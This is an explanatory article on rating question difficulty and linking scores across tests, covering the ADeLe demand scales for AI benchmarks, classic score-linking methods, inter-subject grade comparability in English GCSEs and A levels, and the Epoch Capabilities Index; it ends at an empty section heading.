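Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. Human difficulty may therefore be a better guide when both exams consist only of text. If a chemistry exam relied on diagrams of molecules and a history exam on written passages, a model could score below human chemists because it misread the diagrams, even if it knew as much chemistry.

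## Can difficulty be rated from the questions themselves?

Scores measure difficulty only for the people or models that took the exam. Another approach is to read each question and rate what it requires, such as graduate-level chemistry or a long chain of logic. This rating doesn't depend on who has attempted the question, so it can be made even for an exam that nobody has taken.

The most developed system of this kind is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They wanted measurements that stay the same when new models appear, whereas IRT estimates may change. The ADeLe Team makes the same criticism of studies that count how many separate abilities models have.

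### How ADeLe rates a question

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and verbal comprehension. Five cover knowledge: natural sciences, formal sciences (including mathematics), social sciences and humanities, applied sciences and professions, and everyday knowledge. The other two cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, and volume is how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. A separate percentage, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

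Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5+. A written guide called a rubric describes every level and gives three examples. On most of the knowledge scales, the levels follow the stages of education:

| Level | Stage | Example in natural sciences | Example in applied sciences and professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Living things need food, water and air | Common road signs |
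| 2 | Middle school | The water cycle | First aid for minor injuries |
| 3 | High school | Newton's laws of motion | Legal terms such as "plaintiff" |
| 4 | Undergraduate | Molecular orbital theory | Principles of bridge design |
| 5+ | Graduate or beyond | The six quark flavours | Legal frameworks for regulating AI |

Some of the examples are debatable. Many readers of popular science can name the six quark flavours, but probably far fewer could explain molecular orbital theory, which is rated a level lower.

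Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale. At that speed, one person would need at least 2,900 hours to rate all 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-4o. They gave it one question and one rubric at a time, and it reasoned step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed every question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the others by majority vote. Their agreement index is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they are as scattered as random ones. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. The human raters' agreement with one another before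 the discussions averaged 0.83.

Values above 0.7 usually count as good agreement, but people and GPT-4o could still make the same mistakes. All the human raters had co-written the study, and they reported that some questions were beyond their expertise. Raters also agree easily when a scale doesn't apply. In the natural sciences sample, both the people and GPT-4o rated 23 of the 50 questions at level 0. A stronger test would have chemists rate the chemistry questions and lawyers rate the legal ones.

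### One medical question, step by step

The supplement to Zhou and colleagues' paper includes a question about a 68-year-old woman whose breast cancer has come back twice and spread to her bones. She has pain in the middle of her back and wants to take fewer painkillers. The test-taker has to choose the most appropriate osteopathic technique for her spine from ten options.

On the scale for applied sciences and professions, the rater decides at what stage of education people usually learn the answer. One of the rubric's examples for level 4 is the fundamentals of clinical assessment. Choosing a manual treatment for a spine that cancer may have weakened takes more specialised training, which points to level 5+. The human raters and GPT-4o both chose 5.

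The rater then repeats the process on the other 17 scales. The natural sciences rating covers only the underlying biology, for example, and the logical reasoning rating covers only the inference from the patient's history to the treatment. Unguessability is 90%, because a random guess succeeds one time in ten. The question's highest demand is for professional knowledge, so ADeLe treats the question mainly as a test of that knowledge.

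GPT-4o also took the exam and answered this question correctly, though it had rated the question as very hard. Zhou and colleagues find this strange, but a single success is weak evidence against the rating, since a model can fail most level 5 questions and still get some right.

Raters can also disagree about which scale a question belongs on. One chemistry problem asks how much the enthalpy of sulphur dioxide, a measure of its heat content, rises when the gas is heated to 1,500 K. People rated this problem level 2 on the applied sciences scale and GPT-4o rated it level 4, although the rubrics assign chemistry to natural sciences. On the same scale, people rated a question about the results of fertilisation 0, while GPT-4o rated it 4. Disagreements this large were rare.

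### From ratings to a model's abilities

The next step is to estimate a model's ability on each scale. For natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, which left 3,785 of the 16,108. They plotted a model's success rate at each level, fitted an S-shaped curve, and defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, that level was 4.3.

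This method removes much of the effect of an exam's difficulty mix. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. If an examiner repeated the 699 level 5 questions 500 times each, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same and its ability score would still be 4.3.

The ability still depends on which other demands accompany the one the scale is meant to measure. Suppose level 4 mathematics questions usually also require level 4 reasoning, while level 4 biology questions require only level 2 reasoning. A model that reasons poorly would then get a lower ability for mathematical knowledge than for biological knowledge, even if it knew both subjects equally well. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on how demands occur together in their question set.

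Abilities above 5 are extrapolations, because the rubrics stop at 5+ and the set has few questions at that level for many scales. The best models still answered many of the hardest questions correctly, so the researchers added an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20 to make every curve eventually fall. They gave this point half the total weight in the fit. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so this choice would matter much more for today's leading models. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced quickly since it built version 1.0, and has asked other researchers to help extend it.

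### What the ratings show about exams

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether exams measure what their makers say they measure. They count an exam as measuring an ability if its questions average at least 2 on the scale for that ability, with a standard deviation of at least 1. All demands unrelated to the exam's purpose should average below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria.

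For 14 of the benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities each is meant to measure with those it measures according to this test. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the largest overlap, with 40% of the abilities on either list appearing on both. Nine benchmarks had no overlap. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that met the thresholds was attention to detail.

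An exam can fail the test without neglecting its subject. ChemLLMBench fails on knowledge of natural sciences even though its questions demand a lot of it. This is probably because the level they demand varies too little from question to question. An exam made up entirely of graduate chemistry questions would test chemistry but fail in the same way.

The ratings are more useful for explaining why exams with the same label produce different scores. GPQA's highest demands are for knowledge, and its reasoning demands are mostly around level 3, although developers often cite it as evidence of reasoning. GPQA Diamond has more high-level knowledge demands than the full set and slightly lower reasoning demands. A higher score on GPQA Diamond could therefore come from wider knowledge with no improvement in reasoning. The next table shows DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's scores on four exams that researchers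 have used to test reasoning.

| Exam | Main demands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics, with reasoning at low levels | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Reasoning mostly at level 3, with some at level 4 | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Reasoning around level 3, with high demands for scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Reasoning mostly at level 4 | 13.3% |

The ratings explain the order of these scores better than their size. The model's abilities on the three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5, so on those curves it should solve more than half of the questions whose highest rating is 4. It solved only 13% of OlymMATH Hard, possibly because those questions require high levels of several abilities at once, which a curve for a single ability doesn't capture.

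### Do the ratings predict success on new questions?

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They measured how often the forest gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it missed. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the average scores across models for the full set of ratings and for simpler alternatives.

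| Information used for the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A single difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Predictions from the questions' text were less reliable on unfamiliar material. A small Llama model trained on the full text of the questions matched the ratings on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on unseen ones, where a simpler method based on the average meaning of a question's words scored 0.74. On unseen benchmarks, both lost much more accuracy than the ratings did. People may also be poor at this kind of prediction. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better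 than chance.

The single rating in the table's last row is the simplest way to use a language model to judge difficulty. GPT-4o was asked only to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks this scored 0.70, compared with 0.75 for all the detailed ratings, so most of the improvement over chance did not require rubrics.

The advantage of the rubrics was also less clear for the strongest models. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the average on unseen benchmarks hardly changed, at 0.74. But for the three most accurate models in the study, the detailed ratings did no better than GPT-4o's single one:

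| Model | Detailed ratings by DeepSeek-V3 | Single rating by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| o1-mini | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.73 |

With GPT-4o as the rater, using only the six most useful measures raised the figure for o1 to 0.74. With the full set, the forest may therefore have overfitted, learning patterns that held only in its training data. More varied questions might fix this, but these results don't show that a longer list of ratings predicts a strong model's success on a new exam better than a short one.

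### Is level 4 in chemistry the same as level 4 in law?

Zhou and colleagues intend a given level to mean the same thing on every scale. Other researchers have started to rely on this. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses ADeLe and describes its varied tasks as comparable because they share "absolute demand scales".

The levels have two anchors. The first is the stage of education, so level 4 means undergraduate knowledge in both chemistry and law. The second is the share of people who could answer. After looking at education statistics, the researchers estimated that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer a question at a given level, or one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They applied this as a rule of thumb to all the scales, including those for reasoning and attention, and left a proper calibration to future work.

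The stage of education is a weak basis for comparing the difficulty of chemistry and law. Law is an undergraduate subject in England and a graduate one in the United States, so the same point of contract law could be at level 4 in one country and level 5 in the other. The rubric for applied sciences and professions gives legal examples at levels 3 and 5+ but none at level 4. It is also unclear which scale a legal question belongs on, because the rubrics place law under applied sciences and professions, but two legal questions in the supplement had their highest demand in social sciences and humanities. On one of them, about compulsory medical examinations, people chose level 3 and GPT-4o chose level 5.

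The second anchor, like the world-population scale of Romero and colleagues, reflects both a question's difficulty and how many people study its subject. The same undergraduate question can therefore get a different level under each anchor.

There is also direct evidence that the rule doesn't hold across scales. The rule implies that each extra level makes success ten times rarer on every scale, but Romero and colleagues, relying on a language model, estimated a much higher factor for attention than for knowledge. Their estimates don't separate chemistry from law.

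Zhou and colleagues also call these ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. Under their rule, a thousandth as many people would succeed at level 6 as at level 3. "Twice as demanding" therefore describes the numbers on the scale and doesn't translate simply into how many people succeed.

The accuracy of the predictions can't show whether the levels on different scales match. If someone rewrote the applied sciences rubric so that every question on that scale moved up one level, a random forest would make the same predictions as before, because it uses only the order of the levels. But a model with an ability of 4.3 on both the natural and applied sciences scales would now have an ability of about 5.3 in applied sciences, even though its answers hadn't changed. As in the Rasch model, an AI model's results can't show where one scale should start relative to the other.

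ADeLe rates chemistry, physics and biology questions on a single natural sciences scale, so it does not estimate a model's ability in each subject separately. An analyst could compare a model's success on chemistry and physics questions that have the same natural sciences level and similar ratings on the other scales. The analyst would not need to match two rubrics, but would still have to assume that undergraduate chemistry and undergraduate physics are equally demanding.

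## How do school examiners compare results in different subjects?

School examiners faced the problem of comparing results across subjects long before anyone tested an AI model. A university may have to choose between an applicant with a B in physics and one with an A in English, and pupils want to know which subjects are harder to do well in. Specialists in educational measurement use the term "link" for any rule that converts scores on one test into scores on another.

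Such rules are more than a century old. In *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, Holland describes an early dispute over two scales for marking handwriting. One proposal was to multiply the scores so that both scales averaged 50. In 1914 Truman Kelley showed that this could give absurd results. If scores run from 45 to 55 on one scale and from 10 to 90 on the other, 55 is the top mark on the first but close to average on the second. Kelley recommended z-scores instead.

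### What the two tests have in common

The same calculation can support different conclusions, depending on how similar the tests are. The table lists the main types of link between tests, mostly using Holland's names. A construct is the knowledge or skill that a test is meant to measure.

| Type of link | The tests | Example | What the link allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Forms built to one specification | Two editions of the SAT, a US college admissions test | Using the scores interchangeably |
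| Calibration | Same construct, different reliability | A short and a full-length form | Reading both on one scale, with different margins of error |
| Concordance | Similar constructs, different specifications | The SAT and its rival, the ACT | Matching ranks within a group |
| Battery scaling | Different constructs, same test-takers | SAT verbal and SAT mathematics | Comparing a student's standing on each |
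| Statistical moderation | Different constructs and different test-takers | The SAT's tests in single subjects | Comparing standing, after adjusting for who took each test |
| Prediction, or projection | Any two tests that some people have both taken | A practice SAT and the real one | Estimating a score on a test not yet taken |

The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) divides the field differently. It ranks moderation as the weakest form of linking and includes a version called social moderation, in which people judge which scores match.

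Examiners usually compare subjects by battery scaling or moderation. The SAT's makers used battery scaling when they rescaled its verbal and mathematics scores so that students tested in 1990 had the same distribution on both. A student who scores higher in mathematics than in the verbal test has therefore done better in mathematics, relative to the students of 1990. Holland stresses that a mathematics score still can't be converted into a verbal one. As with z-scores, a student with average scores in both isn't necessarily equally able in both.

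Students chose which SAT subject tests to take, so those who took French differed from those who took physics. To compare the subjects, the examiners used moderation. They estimated from main SAT scores how the same group of students would have done on every subject test. This relies on the strong assumption that students who skipped French would have scored as well in it as French candidates with the same SAT scores. The assumption is hard to believe for students who had never studied French.

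Predicting a student's score on one test from their score on another gives different answers from matching scores by rank. Suppose two tests each have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. For a student who scores 700 on test A, the best linear prediction for test B is 660, because a very high score usually comes partly from luck or from strengths that only test A measures. For a student who scores 660 on test B, the best linear prediction for test A is 628. Matching by rank would pair 700 with 700 in both directions if the two score distributions have the same shape.

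### When can one test replace another?

Equating is the only type of link that makes scores interchangeable. Holland lists five conditions for it, which he and a colleague, Neil Dorans, had set out in 2000:

- Both tests measure the same construct.
- They are equally reliable, so chance affects both sets of scores to the same degree.
- The link is symmetric, so converting a score and then converting it back returns the original.
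- The link is equitable, so no test-taker has a reason to prefer one test.
- The link comes out the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data.

Two tests with the same average score can fail the condition of equity if one is less reliable than the other. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a weak student would average 50 over many attempts. The student has about a 2% chance of passing if the test has a standard error of 5 points, and about a 16% chance if the standard error is 10 points. The weak student should therefore choose the less reliable test, and a strong student the more reliable one.

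Equity is almost impossible to achieve if taken literally. Frederic Lord, a founder of item response theory, argued in 1980 that examiners can equate observed scores only if both tests are perfectly reliable or strictly parallel. No real test is perfectly reliable, and strictly parallel tests don't need equating. *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* finds a mistaken assumption in Lord's proof, although the theorem still holds. It also shows that, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, examiners can always equate two tests of the same ability, even if the tests differ in length or reliability. This result doesn't apply to physics and English, because those tests measure different abilities.

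The last condition is the easiest to check with data. Suppose an examiner matches ranks in physics and English at a school with many physics lessons, and finds that 70 in physics corresponds to 60 in English. At a school with few physics lessons, 70 in physics is rarer and might correspond to 80 in English. Each result is correct for that school's pupils, so no single conversion between the subjects works for both schools. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced two measures of how much a conversion changes from group to group.

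### What Congress asked in 1997

President Clinton proposed new national tests for American schoolchildren in 1997. Some opponents suggested that statistically linking existing tests could make their results comparable without new tests. Congress therefore asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could link state and commercial tests to each other and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a nationwide survey of what pupils know.

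The council's report, *Uncommon Measures* (1999), concluded that it was not feasible to put all these tests on a single scale or to report every pupil's result on the NAEP scale. Reducing the number of tests would not help much unless the remaining ones were very similar. Linking two particular tests might be defensible for some purposes, depending on their content, format, margins of error and uses, and on the consequences of the results for pupils and schools.

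These conclusions concern tests of the same subject. The committee looked at linking tests within each subject, fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics. It mentioned linking reading tests to mathematics tests only as an extreme case, in which a formula is easy to calculate but the resulting scores are ambiguous.

Even tests with the same name turned out to measure somewhat different things. When Virginia changed publishers in 1997, 596 eighth-graders took both the old and the new mathematics tests, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.81. Predictions for the state as a whole were close to the actual results, but those for single districts varied substantially. In some other subjects, the two tests differed so much in content that officials did not try to link them.

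Earlier attempts had also produced links that differed between groups. The most ambitious, in 1972 and 1973, connected eight reading tests, using 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils who each took two tests. The links were reasonably accurate and were similar for boys and girls, but they differed between racial groups. The results were obsolete by the time they came out because the tests had changed. In a later study in North Carolina, 2,824 pupils took questions from the state's mathematics test and from NAEP. The link predicted the state's average well, but the researchers had to shift it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups.

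Links between tests that work for averages can be almost useless for individual pupils. A study of four states' mathematics tests found that a pupil's linked score had a 95% interval almost two standard deviations wide. A pupil whose linked score was exactly average could therefore be anywhere from about the 16th to the 84th percentile.

Links also go out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the states' own tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council suggests that teaching had moved closer to what the state tests covered, which made those tests easier for each new group of pupils, while NAEP stayed about as hard. A link calculated in the first year would then overestimate later pupils' NAEP scores.

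Much of the report's evidence shows links predicting group averages fairly well, and the report did not reject all linking. But it confirmed Mislevy's earlier warning, in *Linking Educational Assessments* (1992), that statistical methods cannot make all tests comparable. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) says the central challenges that Mislevy described are still unsolved.

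### A useful link between two admissions tests

Most US colleges that use admissions tests accept either the SAT or the ACT, so they need to compare applicants who took different tests. The two tests cover similar material to different specifications. In 2018 their owners jointly published tables matching scores on one test to scores on the other, using results from nearly 600,000 students who had taken both, according to ACT (2018). In these tables, reproduced in the Louisiana Board of Regents' *ACT SAT Concordance 2018* (2018), an overall ACT score of 28 corresponds to an SAT total of 1300 to 1320, and an ACT mathematics score of 28 to an SAT mathematics score of 660.

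The College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* explains that matched SAT and ACT scores have the same rank among students who take both tests at about the same time. A college that expects about 1300 on the SAT can use a table of matched scores to set a similar standard for applicants with ACT scores. Without the table, the college would have to rely on its own much smaller records.

The matched score in the table isn't the best prediction of an applicant's score on the other test. For a high scorer, the best prediction is lower. Even the best prediction is imprecise. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.9 and SAT totals have a standard deviation of 200 points, a student's actual SAT total would typically differ from the best prediction by nearly 90 points. The College Board warns against treating matched scores as perfect predictions, converting group averages, or combining sections of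 the two tests into one total. But Sato and Shibayama (2025), in *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating the Predictive Utility of Linked Scores*, report that admissions officers tend to use matched scores as individual predictions without thoroughly checking how well they predict.

The match may also differ between groups. Holland argues that if the links differ substantially for men and women, examiners should consider separate tables, because a single table could disadvantage one sex. He adds that separate tables might look unfair when students are competing for college places. So even two tests of similar material, with hundreds of thousands of shared test-takers, don't quite have a single conversion between their scores.

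### Is a grade in physics worth the same as one in English?

Pupils in England usually take GCSE exams in many subjects at 16, and those who stay on for A levels typically take three at 18. The grades use the same letters or numbers in every subject, so they look comparable. Coe (2007), in *Common Examinee Methods*, distinguishes three meanings of "comparable". Grades are comparable in performance if the pupils' work meets the same criteria. They are statistically comparable if pupils have the same chance of achieving them. They are comparable on a construct if they indicate the same level of some shared quality, such as general academic ability.

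Researchers compare the grades of pupils who sat exams in both subjects. Performance criteria don't help much, because nobody can say whether a page of circuit calculations is better work than an essay on *Macbeth*. If pupils who took both exams average 5.0 in physics and 5.5 in English, physics appears to be half a grade harder. The gap can't be due to physics attracting cleverer or weaker pupils than English, because the same pupils took both exams.

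The Rasch model extends this method to many subjects at once, with a difficulty for each grade in each subject instead of for each question. Even if hardly any pupils take both Latin and media studies, examiners can compare the two through mathematics, which pupils in each subject also take. Researchers link AI benchmarks in much the same way, through AI models tested on more than one benchmark.

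Coe applied the model to the 2004 GCSE results of more than 600,000 pupils. According to *Subject difficulty*, an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, he started with 37 subjects that many pupils took, removed ten that fitted the model badly, and added some with fewer pupils to reach 34. The hardest were Latin, German, Spanish and French, and the easiest were physical education, textiles, drama and media studies.

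*Inter-subject comparability of examination standards in GCSE and GCE in England*, a later analysis by He, Stockford and Meadows, covered four years of GCSE and A level results. It also found that the same grade required different levels of ability, as estimated by the model, in different subjects. The differences varied from grade to grade, so a single correction for each subject would not be enough. French could be half a grade harder than history at the top of the scale but no harder in the middle.

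### Does a lower average mean a harder exam?

Because pupils choose many of their subjects, average grades can differ between exams that are equally hard. *The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty* simulates 10,000 pupils who would average almost the same grade, about 4.67, in mathematics, physics, chemistry and art if they all took every subject. Any difference that appears after they choose their subjects must therefore come from those choices.

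A simple example shows roughly how large the bias from subject choice could be. Suppose mathematics is compulsory and art is optional. Half of the pupils would do one grade better in art than in mathematics, and the other half one grade worse, so the exams are equally hard on average. If four fifths of the pupils who take art come from the half that is better at it, art candidates do 0.6 of a grade better in art than in mathematics. Comparing the results of pupils who sat both exams would wrongly make art look easier. The bias shrinks if pupils choose both subjects based on their talent for them, but it disappears only if choice affects results in both equally.

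Differences in teaching and effort are another possible cause. *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2023*, from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, lists the time and resources that schools give to each subject, the quality of the teaching and the motivation of the pupils. A school that teaches mathematics for four hours a week and French for two should expect lower results in French, even if the two exams are equally demanding. Native speakers, however, may do much better in the language than in their other subjects, which makes the exam look easier than it is for someone learning the language at school.

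Ofqual also compares pupils with similar earlier results, which removes some of the difference in general attainment. The comparison can't account for a gift for languages that earlier exams didn't measure, or for a school's decision to give French fewer hours.

Whether these objections matter depends on what the comparison is for. A pupil who wants to know their chances of a high grade may not care whether a subject is hard because of the exam or the teaching, so they need only statistical comparability. The effect of choice is still a problem, because a pupil who would normally avoid physics may do worse in it than those who chose it. An examiner deciding whether the physics paper is too demanding needs to know what caused the gap.

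A more basic objection is that no single ability underlies Latin, physics and drama, so there is no common basis for comparing them. Coe replies that researchers can compare subjects as indicators of whatever ability they share, without claiming that the subjects are alike in other respects. The model's fit gives this some support, especially at A level, where *Subject difficulty* reports that only one of 33 large subjects failed to fit a single dimension. The GCSE evidence is weaker because Coe had to remove more than a quarter of his original subjects.

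But a good fit shows mainly that pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. It doesn't show whether the French exam is harder or pupils across the whole country are weaker at French. An alternative is to model a separate ability for each natural group of subjects, such as the sciences or the languages. It is then more plausible to put French and German on the same scale, but comparing French with physics still requires an assumption about how the two scales line up.

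### What England's regulator decided

Ofqual opened a debate on comparing subjects in December 2015 with six working papers. One of them, *Inter-Subject Comparability of Exam Standards in GCSE and A Level* (2015), found no consensus on the best way to measure differences between subjects, or on whether and how to correct them. Ofqual then decided against aligning all subjects. Ofqual (2018) explains that it would adjust a single subject only in an "exceptional and compelling case", and that statistics such as Rasch results would be only part of the evidence. It would also consider the concerns of subject associations and university admissions staff.

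In November 2018 Ofqual left standards unchanged in A level physics, chemistry, biology, French, German and Spanish. Yet the statistics placed the sciences among the most severely graded A levels, with languages not far behind, according to Staufenberg's *Ofqual won't relax grade boundaries for science and MFL A-levels*. One reason for caution, given in Ofqual's *Reviewing inter-subject comparability*, is that easier science grades could lead universities to admit students who aren't equipped for their courses.

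Statistical alignment makes grades more comparable between subjects but less comparable between years. If physics pupils average half a grade less in physics than in their other subjects, examiners can close the gap only by awarding a B for some work that would have earned a C the year before. Keeping the old standard has a drawback too. In *Severe grading in Modern Foreign Languages A level*, Oxford's Faculty of Medieval and Modern Languages (2018) was concerned that a continuing lack of confidence in grading would affect how many pupils study languages.

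A year later Ofqual reached a different decision on GCSE languages. Its *Inter-subject comparability in GCSE modern foreign languages* announces an adjustment to French and German but not Spanish. Schools Week's *Ofqual to make it easier to get top grades* put the likely gain at a quarter to half a grade for some pupils from 2020, and reported that entries in French and German had fallen by more than 30% since 2014. Entries in Spanish had been rising, which Ofqual took into account.

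Ofqual's adjustment aligned French and German with Spanish at grade 4 and above, not with the average subject. In Coe's data from 2004, Spanish was one of the four hardest GCSEs. If that was still true in 2019, all three languages remained harder than most other subjects after the change. In *Do proposed adjustments to grading in GCSE languages go far enough* (2019), FFT Education Datalab called the adjustment long overdue but questioned whether it was large enough.

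## How do statistical models put different benchmarks on one scale?

Researchers in England compare GCSE subjects through the pupils who sat both exams. The same method suits AI models, because a single model can take dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used it to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses this formula:

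score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model gets one number, its ability, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The formula predicts a score of 50% when a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It is close to the Rasch model, but it predicts a percentage on a whole benchmark instead of the chance of success on one item.

The slope mostly reflects how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark whose questions all have a Rasch difficulty of 1 has a slope of 1 in this formula, while one with half its questions at −1 and half at 3 has a slope of about 0.45.

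### Three models and two exams

Suppose models A and B take a chemistry exam and a mathematics exam, while model C takes only mathematics.

| Model | Chemistry score | Mathematics score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | – | 73% | 2 |

The last column comes from the scores in four steps:

1. Set the chemistry exam's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. These values are arbitrary.
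2. Find the abilities of A and B from their chemistry scores. A score of 50% means an ability of 0, and 73% means an ability of 1.
3. Use A and B to find the mathematics exam's slope and difficulty. The natural logarithms of their odds in mathematics are about −3 and −1. One unit of ability therefore raises this number by 2, so the slope is 2. B would need another half unit of ability to reach 50%, so the difficulty is 1.5.
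4. Find C's ability from its mathematics score. The logarithm of its odds is 1, which with a slope of 2 puts C half a unit above the exam's difficulty, at 2.

B's chemistry score and C's mathematics score are both 73%, but C's ability is one unit higher than B's. The formula also predicts that C would score 88% in chemistry, an exam it never took.

This calculation assumes that A and B are each equally able in both subjects. Suppose instead that both are one unit weaker in mathematics than in chemistry, with mathematical abilities of −1 and 0. The mathematics exam then has a difficulty of 0.5, and C's ability in mathematics is 1. Both assumptions give the same five scores in the table, so even a perfect fit can't show which one is right.

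Adding models helps only if their relative strengths differ. If some are better at chemistry and others at mathematics, no single set of abilities will reproduce all the scores, and the errors will show that the fit is missing something. If every model has the same advantage in chemistry, the fit will attribute it to an easier chemistry exam. The method resembles what school examiners call battery scaling, which compares standing within a group of test-takers without making scores on different tests interchangeable.

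### Where is zero, and how long is a unit?

An arbitrary choice like the one in step 1 is unavoidable. As in the Rasch model, the predicted scores stay the same if every ability and difficulty shifts by the same amount. They also stay the same if every ability and difficulty doubles while every slope halves. Ho and colleagues therefore gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests common sense by asking what a word in a short sentence refers to. When they used other benchmarks for this purpose, the estimates changed very little. That check tests only the choice of zero and unit, not whether the models are equally able in different subjects.

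On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. Only differences between abilities are meaningful. In a version of the analysis that included older models, an early GPT-3 model had an ability of 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable. They also warn that the estimates for early models rely on little data.

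Comparing differences in this way is valid only if the S-shaped curve is right. Under the logistic formula, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark takes about 18 times as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 51%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. With that line, both rises take the same amount of extra ability. The curve and the line fitted the data almost equally well, so we can't tell from the scores how much extra ability a point near the top of a benchmark represents. This matters a lot when the leading models score above 90%.

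### How well does one number per model fit?

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for the 179 models on the 38 benchmarks, about a fifth. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks to each other. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. The other results came from outside sources, where conditions often varied from model to model.

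Fitting the model means finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit accounts for 86% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.86), with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to separate AI models released years apart, but poor for explaining a five-point gap between two current ones.

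Some of that 86% is also easy to achieve, since any method that accounts for benchmark difficulty will predict low scores on hard benchmarks. Within single benchmarks, the average R² was 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete successfully half the time. They fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had results, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. For GPT-5, the line predicts about three hours, compared with METR's estimate of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

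Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well than the combined scale. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath's was 0.97, but it was based on only about ten models. The combined scale seems to capture general progress better than most single exams. However, newer models do better at almost everything, so two measures of progress will usually agree. METR's tasks are also mainly in software. For both reasons, the agreement is weak evidence that the scale has the relative difficulty of chemistry and mathematics right.

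Researchers can use the scale to measure progress, because gains on it don't shrink as scores on a benchmark approach the maximum. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To see how much this depended on the choice of benchmarks, they repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

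They also tested whether developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Using benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they estimated models' abilities once from benchmarks that major developers had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so this is at most weak evidence of tuning.

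### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

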